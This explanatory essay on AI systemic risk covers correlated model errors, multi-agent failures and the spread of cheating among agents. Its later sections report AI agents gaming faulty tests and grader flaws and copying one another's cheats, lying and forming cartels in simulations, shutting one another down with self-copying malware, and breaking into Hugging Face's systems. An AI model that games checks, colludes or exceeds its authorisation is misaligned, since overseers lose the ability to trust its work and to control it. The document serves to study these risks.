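In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI's contribution to research is growing so quickly that, even if improvements slowed to half their current rate, it could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow a further millionfold within a decade. That is roughly a fourfold increase every year, whereas the number of human researchers grows by a few per cent a year. They conclude that a century's worth of technological progress, and the challenges that come with it, might arrive in less than ten years.

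The history of nuclear weapons illustrates what this compression would do. The United States tested the first bomb in 1945, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. If technology had advanced ten times as fast during those 23 years while diplomats worked at their usual pace, 230 years' worth of inventions would have arrived before the treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare today's decision-makers to those of 1925, who could not have foreseen in any detail the problems that the next hundred years of technology would bring. They want institutions to prepare for new inventions before they arrive, since there may be no time to learn from each one before the next.

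Their conclusion also depends on research effort turning into working technology, which is open to doubt. In Cotra's simple model, if experiments mattered as much as labour and could not increase, a millionfold rise in labour would speed up discovery a thousandfold, before accounting for discoveries getting harder. The gain could be tiny in fields that depend strictly on experiments, since better design cannot shorten a trial that must follow patients for five years. A century of progress in a decade is therefore most plausible in mathematics and software, and least plausible in fields where researchers must build things, grow them or wait.

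### Slow diffusion, and the gap between capability and power

The best-known case against such rapid change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its large effects on the economy and society will take decades. The term covers technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable.

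Their timescale follows from separating three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption happens when people and organisations use the products and rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own limits on its speed, so rapid invention need not lead to rapid adoption. The first public power stations opened in the 1880s, but factories didn't see most of the benefit until the 1920s, after their owners had abandoned buildings laid out around a central steam engine. In slides on the same theme, Narayanan also stresses the big gap between models and products, since a model's test scores don't show whether anything built on it is useful.

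Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. A model that could run a chemical plant has no power over one until somebody connects it to the plant, and the owner decides how much to delegate and what to monitor. They expect that as AI improves, controlling it will make up a growing share of human work. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and institutions, and AI can add to those tools. On this view, a more capable model threatens human control only if people give it power.

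From this they derive a policy of resilience, in which society prepares to absorb and repair harms it can't predict. They oppose drastic measures premised on uncontrollable superintelligence, and think such measures would do serious damage if AI turned out to be normal. They present all this as the most likely outcome, without giving probabilities. In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan makes explicit that the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announce an institute that will measure progress towards self-improving AI. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

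Economic statistics at the end of 2026 mostly support them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included. The effect is small mainly because most of the extra spending goes on imports. Furman assumes a share of three quarters, and says that trade data suggest it could be higher. This figure is weak evidence about AI's powers, because spending as much on empty warehouses would raise GDP by a similar amount. Furman's judgement that the productivity gains from using AI are "debatable and not large" is more relevant. Carollo and colleagues also find only small effects on productivity so far, and report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

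Furman does expect labour productivity to grow faster, at about 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, according to the Chinese-language article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026). That is well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley predict. After forty years, the extra percentage point would make workers about 50% more productive than they would otherwise have been, which would be a large change at an ordinary speed. Furman also estimates that perhaps a tenth of firms have already worked out how to gain a lot from AI. Early figures can also mislead. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) notes that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had, when a productivity boom driven by information technology was already under way.

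The statistics and METR's findings conflict less than they seem to, because slow diffusion restrains some users much more than others. A hospital that wants to use AI must satisfy regulators, train its staff and replace old software. An AI company that invents a better research assistant can give it to its own researchers immediately, so Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply least to AI research. They also do little to slow anyone who wants to do harm and doesn't care about liability, reliability or professional standards. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to doubt that society will soon depend on AI for everything, but it gives us little reason to dismiss the danger of giving many people new powers.

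### Powers in many hands

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, is the standard statement of this danger. He suggested that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has first left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home. Most people would never have made one, but among billions, he writes, there is always "some residual fraction of humans" who would.

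Nuclear weapons are difficult to make, which is why few governments and no private citizens have them. AI might remove such difficulties by supplying expertise that used to take years to acquire. AI Impacts describes an argument of this kind, called "catastrophic tools", in which AI speeds up the development of dangerous technologies and widens access to them. It also gives two replies. People may develop a dangerous technology but never use it, and technologies that could cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with advanced AI. The economist Robin Hanson objected more generally, in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage.

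A calculation shows why even a tiny chance per person would matter. Suppose a billion people use AI, and each has a one in ten billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

At 9.5% a year, the chance of a catastrophe rises to about 63% over ten years. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured p. If p were a thousand times smaller, the yearly chance would be 0.01%. The lack of a catastrophe so far can't yet settle how large the risk is, because even at 9.5% a year, the world would have about a two in three chance of getting through four years without one.

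Safeguards and defences reduce p. Suppose AI companies stop nine attempts in ten, because their models refuse or their staff close the account, and repaired software, disease surveillance and stocks of medicine then defeat nine in ten of the rest. The yearly chance falls to 0.1%, which still adds up to about 9.5% over a century. This hundredfold improvement assumes that the two layers fail independently. The people who get past a company's safeguards are probably more skilled than those who don't, and if the second layer stops only half of them, the yearly chance is 0.5%.

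Outer defences favour Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of resilience because they work whichever model the attacker used, including a published one with its safeguards removed. AI can also strengthen these defences. Suppose AI makes every attacker five times as likely to succeed, and defenders use it to stop 95% of the attempts they would previously have missed. The yearly chance then falls from 9.5% to about 2.5%. But the defenders are often hospitals, water companies and governments, which adopt new technology slowly. For some years the attackers might have the fivefold gain while most defenders had gained nothing, and the yearly chance would then be about 39%.

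The example also unrealistically spreads the danger evenly over a billion users. Perhaps only a thousand of them would ever try to cause a catastrophe, each with a one in ten thousand chance of success. The total risk would still be 9.5% a year, but if investigators could find those thousand people, they could remove the danger without restricting anyone else. Bostrom, by contrast, thought that stabilising a vulnerable world would take greatly amplified policing and global governance, and surveillance on that scale could itself lead to permanent disempowerment.

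The catastrophes in this calculation need not be existential. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade, and humanity could recover from either. If any user could end civilisation alone, the case would violate the premise that no single system is fatal, and having more users would only make a familiar danger more likely. Repeated disasters could still have a combined effect. At 9.5% a year, they would come about once a decade, and a world that needed fifty years to recover from each would never fully recover. But such disasters would probably also destroy data centres and leave fewer people with working AI, so the rate wouldn't stay the same.

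Users' chances of causing a catastrophe are also linked. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an easy method exists, and that if it does, ten users on average will succeed with it in the year. The average user's chance is still one in ten billion, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 1%, because all the successes occur in the 1% of cases where the method exists. No pattern of dependence can push the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe above np, which is 10% here, so assuming independence is already close to the worst case for a given p. Dependence mainly increases this risk by raising p, as when one person's success teaches others the method. But when a disaster requires many failures together, as with the hospitals that all ran the same software, dependence makes it far more likely even if p stays the same.

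## When many systems fail at once

Large numbers bring safety when the things that go wrong are unrelated. An insurer that covers a hundred thousand houses can predict fairly well how many will burn down next year, because a fire in Leeds doesn't make a fire in Lisbon more likely. But an earthquake could bankrupt the company, because every house in a city may collapse at once. A monoculture exposes AI systems to the same risk of failing together.

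### Why numbers bring safety, and when they don't

Suppose that N systems make errors with the same variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean), and that any two systems' errors have the same correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always move together. To find the variance of the average error, we add the N variances to the N(N − 1) covariances between different systems, each of which equals ρσ², and divide by N²:

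Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

As N grows, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same, so adding systems cannot push the variance of their average below ρσ². If the errors are uncorrelated, the average of a thousand systems has a thousandth of one system's variance. If the correlation is 0.5, the average of two systems has 75% of one system's variance, the average of ten has 55%, and the average of a thousand has just over 50%.

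The difference is larger for rare failures. If a thousand systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, about ten will fail in a typical year and rarely more than twenty. The chance that half of them fail in the same year is less than 1 in 10^700.

Now suppose that all thousand systems share a flaw with a 1 in 200 chance each year of stopping them all, and that other causes of failure are half as common as before. Each system still has about a 1% chance of failing in a given year. But in an ordinary year only about five fail, and about once in two centuries all thousand do. Someone comparing the two designs after twenty years would probably prefer the one with the shared flaw, because there is a 90% chance that the flaw hasn't stopped the systems yet, in which case that design will have had about half as many failures.

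The correlation between any two of these systems is about 0.5, but we can't infer from this how bad the worst year would be. Suppose instead that nothing fails in 49 years out of 50, and that in the fiftieth a common shock gives each system an even chance of failing. The average failure rate is still 1% and the correlation about 0.5, but roughly five hundred systems survive the bad year. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the systems share and what would set off a failure.

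A shared flaw does extra harm when help is limited, as with the hospitals that couldn't take one another's patients. Financial firms face the same problem with their reserves. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the capital a firm needs to cover its AI agents' recoverable losses at a 99% standard of safety. A firm with a single agent needs $2,245. With 256 independent agents, it needs only $153 per agent, but if they all run on one base model, it needs $782 per agent. Adding agents therefore still lowers the capital needed for each when they share a model, but by less. The calculation excludes losses that money can't repair.

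### How alike are AI models?

Using models from different companies may not avoid shared flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models and measured how often two models gave the same answer to questions they both got wrong. It left out questions that either model got right because two accurate models will agree on most questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

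Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they shared neither. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

The comparison with random choice shows that models' errors are far from independent, but it probably exaggerates how much of the overlap comes from flaws peculiar to AI. Some wrong answers are plausible enough that people choose them too. And if the answer key contains mistakes, good models will agree on the right answer and the test will count their agreement as a shared error.

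The overlap weakens any check in which one AI model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging less accurate models overrated them, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. A second model's opinion is therefore less useful than its accuracy suggests. This matters for the premise that correction fails, because if developers rely on one model to catch another's misbehaviour, a shared blind spot could let it go undetected everywhere at once.

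In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues also had up to twenty firms rank the same applicants, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If twenty firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of this is fair, because the firms had the same job description and an applicant unsuited to the job should do badly everywhere. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other firms to apply to.

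More recent work suggests that better models may make the problem worse. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each response that could be explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the remainders. These were more strongly correlated between more capable models, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. The variance of the average remainder could not fall below 0.010 however many models took part. This is the floor ρσ² from the formula, and it is about half the variance of a single model, 0.021. However, seven models make only 21 pairs, and Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company did have an effect in their much larger samples.

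Agreement can also be useful. In a simulated market for one asset, Ross and colleagues found that AI traders kept the price closer to its true value than traders who bought and sold at random did. They then showed every AI trader the same commentary, in which the displayed fair value was said to be 25–30% too high, along with an instruction to use the lower estimate. In a market with only AI traders, the price then strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it had with the random traders. The experiment partly measured obedience to that instruction, but someone spreading false news to thousands of trading agents would also be relying on their obedience.

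### A simulated market of AI advisers

AI systems with similar opinions don't necessarily fail at the same time. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) distinguishes similar opinions from simultaneous failure in a simulation of wealth management, in which each client has an AI agent that forms a view of the market, chooses investments, checks the risk and trades. The simulation uses real returns on twenty large American stocks. Its AI providers have market shares like those of today's chatbots, one of which had 80.5% of worldwide use in September 2026.

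Kohli first asks how many independent investors would vary as much as all these agents do together. If the average correlation between agents' views is ρ, the effective number is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], which approaches 1/ρ as N grows. The correlation depends on three quantities. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in an agent's views comes from its own client's circumstances, and that 48% of the rest is common to all models, a figure taken from the floor that Ross and colleagues measured. The third quantity, H, is the sum of the providers' squared market shares, here 0.66, and it measures how often two agents use the same provider. This gives

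ρ = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

so the effective number is about 2.0, whether the agents serve a thousand clients or ten million. Kohli calls this limit the monoculture floor. Even an endless supply of equally popular providers would raise the number only to 3.5, because the part common to all models would remain.

In the simulation, a market with two effective opinions did not crash more often. Agents that share an opinion mostly sell one share to buy another, so they crowd into the same companies without pulling money out of the whole market. The market-wide sell-offs came from automatic safety rules. Some agents cut their holdings when prices became too volatile, and others halved them when a client had lost more than 15%. Since all the agents watched the same prices, they sold together, and the falling prices triggered more of these rules.

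The remedies followed the same pattern. Kohli tested them with agents managing 5% of the market, and measured the worst 1% of the five-day falls that the agents caused. Spreading clients equally over ten providers changed these falls by 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding random noise to the agents' opinions made the falls up to 12% larger and cost clients more than 2% a year. Three remedies made the falls smaller: varying the thresholds of the safety rules (by 52%), limiting the agents' daily trading (35%), and spreading each trade over five days (24%). Together, these three reduced the falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients.

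Having a variety of providers did help when someone fed false news to only one of them. The market fell by about 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same false news reached every provider, variety made no difference. The same distinction should matter outside finance. Hospitals could buy their admissions software from ten companies and still turn ambulances away at the same moment, if all ten products stop admissions at 95% occupancy.

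The damage in the simulation was serious but limited. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents holding 10% of the market, the agents deepened a fall of nearly 40% by 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, they slightly raised the market's lowest point, because they had sold early and begun to buy back. Under the main assumptions, selling never grew without limit, since each further sale moved the price less than the one before. But regulators could easily miss the danger, because yearly volatility rose only from 19.5% to 19.7% even when agents held 15% of the market.

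Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The simulation also leaves out traders who might anticipate the selling. These traders could soften the fall by buying at low prices, or worsen it by selling first. The results are better evidence of which mechanism to look for than of how large a real crash would be.

### Hidden dependence in companies and infrastructure

Companies often can't tell what their AI systems have in common. Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on this problem, *The AI resilience challenge*, on 23 November 2026. The university warned in its announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), that failures could spread across entire industries. According to Cueto's *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026), the researchers distinguish concentration, where systems share models, providers or infrastructure, from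 correlation, where systems without a common supplier still fail in similar ways because they use similar data or decision logic.

A map of suppliers would show most of the concentration but little of the correlation. An outage at a shared provider is obvious within minutes, but correlated systems may keep running and make similar bad decisions, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out. A bank that wrongly refuses loans to one kind of customer may notice nothing unusual if its competitors refuse the same customers.

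The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. They did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, so the report shows where experienced people see exposure but gives no odds. Its most useful suggestion is to watch the insurance market. An insurer can cover a thousand unrelated accidents more easily than one flaw that brings claims from a thousand customers, so rising premiums, lower limits and new exclusions could be early signs that AI risks are becoming unmanageable. Those signs haven't appeared yet. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that insurers including QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions.

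A shared failure in ordinary business mostly costs money, but one in electricity or water supply can do more harm. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, contrasts a faulty AI model at a bank, which might send somebody an unnecessary fraud alert, with one at a utility, which might leave people without power or water. AI is becoming essential to running electricity grids, transport and communications networks in the United States. AI in turn depends on data centres, which need electricity, water and telecommunications.

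This makes failure more likely and recovery harder. If a grid operator needed an AI model to restart the grid, and the model ran in a data centre without power, each would need the other to start first. Backup generators and staff who can run the grid by hand would prevent this deadlock. Pendleton and colleagues worry particularly about the staff, because they expect AI to gradually displace human labour and leave people fewer chances to intervene. They want operators to add safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive. AI in a control room need not make the grid more fragile, though, if the operator can still run the grid without it and regularly practises doing so.

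### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, computer failures hit at least seven large American organisations, and many people suspected a common cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the order of events. On 11 November, Microsoft's email and workplace services failed worldwide. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency on 17 November.

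The stated causes have little in common. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing over the summer, and said that neither AI nor agents had caused the outage. JPMorgan reported a software bug, and Apple a faulty internal update. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government attributed the aviation failure to the replacement of old copper wires with fibre. The Trump administration said there was no indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies said much the same.

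Unrelated accidents can cluster by chance. If outages this newsworthy happened independently and averaged two a week, a week with seven or more would come about once every four years. If they averaged one a week, it would come about once in 230 years. The cluster is therefore weak evidence of a common cause unless we know the normal rate. It is also weaker evidence because reporters probably look harder for outages after the first few.

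There is better evidence for an indirect link between AI and some of the failures. In October, researchers using AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and the authorities urged everybody to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after being patched, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency itself mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance, which is compatible with his account. VandeHei and Allen also relay a newspaper report that bank executives and NSA officials told lawmakers that rushed patches had contributed to some of that week's outages.

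VandeHei and Allen go further and say the outages are most likely "the first true wave of unintended consequences" of powerful AI. That is too strong, because their own list of causes includes old copper wire, and Microsoft's defect dates from the summer. The evidence supports the narrower claim that when AI finds a flaw in widely used software, all its users have to repair it at about the same time, and the repairs can cause new failures. No AI system needs to malfunction for this to happen. It may happen again soon, because in the same week as the last outages Oracle released an urgent repair for Java, another very widely used language, after a start-up used AI to help find a bug in it.

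### Shared repair and the size of the damage

A supplier can also repair a shared flaw for all its customers at once. If a thousand hospitals use a thousand different programs, a thousand teams must find and fix their own mistakes, and some will do it badly or never. If they all use one program, a single good team can correct a mistake everywhere within hours of finding it. Suppose each system has a 1% chance of failing each year, as before, but repairs take a day for the shared program and ten days for the separate ones. The hospitals with the shared program then lose a tenth as many days on average, although they all lose the same days. A society with a few days' reserves might well be better off with the shared program.

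A repair helps only if it reaches the systems that need it. A computer that can't start can't download a correction, and a supplier that relies on its own failed system may be unable to send one. The channel that delivers repairs can also deliver a faulty update. In 2024, according to the Zurich report, a faulty update to a security program disabled about 8.5 million devices. That outage did not directly involve AI.

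Engineers can reduce this danger by sending an update to a small group of customers first, which resembles Kohli's remedy of spreading trades over several days. But slow security updates carry a risthat Kohli's traders don't face. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use AI to analyze security patches, find the flaw each one repairs, and exploit it. A slow release therefore makes a simultaneous accident less likely but gives attackers more time to target customers who don't have the patch yet.

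Deliberate attacks can also make rare failures more likely. The shared flaw that strikes once in 200 years does so by accident, but an attacker who knows about it can choose when to trigger it, and can wait until several such flaws are available to use together. Using different suppliers gives some protection because the attacker then needs a separate flaw for each one, unless their models are as alike as the studies of shared errors suggest.

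Even so, a simultaneous failure is not by itself a catastrophe, let alone an existential one. The flights that stopped on 13 November resumed the same day. To threaten a civilisation, a shared failure would have to affect things people can't live without, in most parts of the world, for longer than stocks and improvised substitutes last. A sudden halt is unlikely to last that long because, like a blackout, it is obvious and people usually know how to fix it.

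Shared bad judgement could last longer. Suppose AI advisers around the world recommend the same high-yielding variety of wheat, each for good local reasons, and farmers stop growing the others. Harvests are excellent for years, until a new fungus destroys the crop worldwide in one season. The loss would be terrible, but farmers could sow other varieties the next spring if someone had kept the seeds.

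## When AI agents influence one another

AI systems can fail together through a shared flaw even if they never interact. When they do interact, through messages, shared files or market prices, a group can also do harm that no test of its individual members would have revealed. Similarly, in a well-run company, one employee registers new suppliers and another approves payments to them. Neither can steal much alone, but together they could invent a supplier and pay it, and an auditor who examined each employee's powers separately would find nothing wrong.

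### How safe members make an unsafe group

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents are trying to achieve. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to coordinate their actions, as when two dispatchers send ambulances to the same crash and leave another emergency unattended. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when rival fishing fleets deplete a stock that could have sustained them all. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. For example, pricing agents at neighbouring petrol stations might learn that they all earn more if none undercuts the others.

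These failures can all happen even when each fleet's agent is aligned and does exactly what its owner wants. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligned agents can still come into conflict when their owners' interests diverge.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) studied a conflict of this kind. The set-up, as quoted in a web summary, *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*, gave three copies of one model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents often tried to shut one another down and sometimes used self-copying malware. Rewriting a program is a harmless task, and the danger came entirely from giving the agents incompatible versions of it.

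Fixing one failure can make another worse. Agents trained to cooperate will coordinate better, but they may also collude more easily. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated market. When Anthropic left this training out of a later model, the behaviour disappeared.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make such failures more likely. Three are private information, a lack of trust and weak security. The other four matter most for a combined effect. Through network effects, a small change in a few agents or their connections can change how the whole group behaves. Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep adapting to one another and create self-reinforcing feedback. Selection pressures favour agents that win, even by behaving badly. Emergent agency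 means that a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-known cascade among automated systems happened long before today's AI agents. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund manager used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures (75,000 contracts whose value follows the stock market). The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

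American regulators later found that high-speed trading programs had bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund manager's program responded to the high trading volume by selling faster, although the number of real buyers had barely increased. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

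A simple model shows how the feedback works. Suppose that ordinary trading amounts to B contracts a minute, and that traders resell each contract the program sells k times during the following minute. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, it then sells

S′ = 0.09 × (B + kS)

in the next, so each sale leads to 0.09k further sales. If k is 10, that is 0.9, and the program eventually sells ten times as fast as it would without any reselling. If k is 12, each sale leads to 1.08 more, and selling accelerates until something stops it. These values of k are invented, and economists still disagree about how much the original sale mattered. A trader in London later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market that day.

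Hammond and colleagues cite research on the 2010 flash crash as evidence that errors that are acceptable in isolation can compound in a network. The crash also shows how quickly people can correct such a failure. An automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds, and buyers returned when trading resumed. The pause worked because the exchange could stop everyone at once and because the companies behind the shares were still worth as much as they had been an hour earlier.

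### The arithmetic of spread

The same calculation applies to anything that passes from one agent to another. If each agent that adopts a behaviour passes it to R others on average, and R is below 1, a single case leads to

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

cases in all, counting the first. That is 5 cases if R is 0.8 and 20 if R is 0.95. When R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the behaviour can spread until it runs short of agents that haven't adopted it. Even then it may die out early by chance. Under the usual assumption about randomness, about 42% of chains that start from one case fizzle out when R is 1.5. A chain that survives in a large, well-mixed population reaches about 58% of it.

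R depends on how easily agents influence one another and on how many others they meet. If an agent passes a behaviour on in a fraction p of its meetings and meets k others, R is pk, so the behaviour can spread when k exceeds 1/p. Better training might halve p, but R would still double if agents came to deal with four times as many others. If a share v of agents can't be influenced at all, R falls to (1 − v)R, so a behaviour with an R of 4 stops spreading once three quarters of agents are immune.

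An R below 1 is reassuring only if few agents start the behaviour independently. At an R of 0.8, each independent case leads to an average of five cases in total, including itself, so ten thousand independent cases lead to about fifty thousand. To judge the danger, we need to know how often the behaviour starts independently as well as how readily it spreads.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured both. The 17 experiments, whose designs Vaid fixed in advance, involved 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks and told agents to give up and explain if they couldn't do the task properly. Cheating meant writing code designed to pass the faulty test anyway.

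Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of members' work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had nobody to copy. Much of this rise came from one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, and 30 of 68 cheated. After Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents in teams did. The agents had apparently read a description of the checking procedure as permission to cheat, and being in a team had little effect.

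Agents began copying cheats in later rounds. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a further experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the model Vaid used most, and from 9% to 86% in an older one. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't prove that Claude models in general are immune, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

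Agents might copy a cheat because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed, or because it shows them a method that works. More accurate checks should stop the copying in the first case, but in the second, even a rejected cheat is dangerous while other agents can see it. Vaid found evidence for both explanations. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission matters. But most agents still copied the cheat, and when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

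Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others were always honest. The share of the remaining 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one. The planted cheater explains little of the early cheating, because about 21 agents cheated at the start and only six could see its work. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, which gave the behaviour many places to spread from.

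The habit didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents were given a new problem within the same conversation. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, barely higher than the 32%. Current agents mostly forget what they have seen when a conversation ends, which limits how far bad habits spread. Agents with long memories would lose some of that protection.

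All the tasks were programming problems that an agent could not pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Agents would have less reason to copy a cheat on tasks they could usually pass honestly.

### How easily can people stop it?

Early warnings greatly reduced cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they saw a single cheater and no warning. That number fell to 12 after one honest teammate warned the others, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

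*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found stronger protection against a different kind of spread. The researchers, who worked partly within a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, studied messages that persuade an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. Some ideas were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others hostile, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers used a language model to improve the messages over many generations, then passed them along chains of agents that met in pairs.

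Some messages spread well. Agents that stored one among their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so by the 1/p rule, two meetings each would be enough for it to keep spreading. Agents that stored it elsewhere passed it on in only 17% of meetings and would need about six meetings each. But a short warning about messages of this kind made agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome it. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the message.

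The ideas also tended to weaken as they spread. An appeal for AI rights became a general call for agents to treat one another with respect, and a message about American dominance turned into a remark about the software the agents ran on. Harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones, and some models refused to pass on anything that copied itself. The researchers' usual methods produced no successful message on an imitation social network they built, and they found no sign of very successful spread on a real social network for agents. They conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

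The two studies differ mainly in what spread. A message that tells its reader to copy it looks suspicious, and developers can warn agents about it in advance, whereas a teammate's working code looks helpful. Developers could therefore protect agents against strange manifestos fairly easily and still struggle to stop them from learning bad habits from teammates whose work they need to read.

Agents can also police one another. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case study in which Google DeepMind asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents shared a library of accepted proofs, and the instructions forbade cheating. They solved 37 problems honestly before one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Others learned how to exploit it from the library, and within half an hour they had done so on all 34 remaining problems.

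Altogether 14% of the agents cheated, including 5% that had at first refused. Another 24% resisted without being asked, by checking suspicious proofs, warning others or complaining to the organisers. The remaining 62% never noticed. The whistleblowers relied on the same open library that had spread the trick, so cutting off communication would have made the fraud harder to copy but also harder to detect. They still failed to save the problem set. Their complaints went to an address nobody was monitoring, and the researchers read them only after the run had ended.

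### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated agent collective attacking without authorisation.

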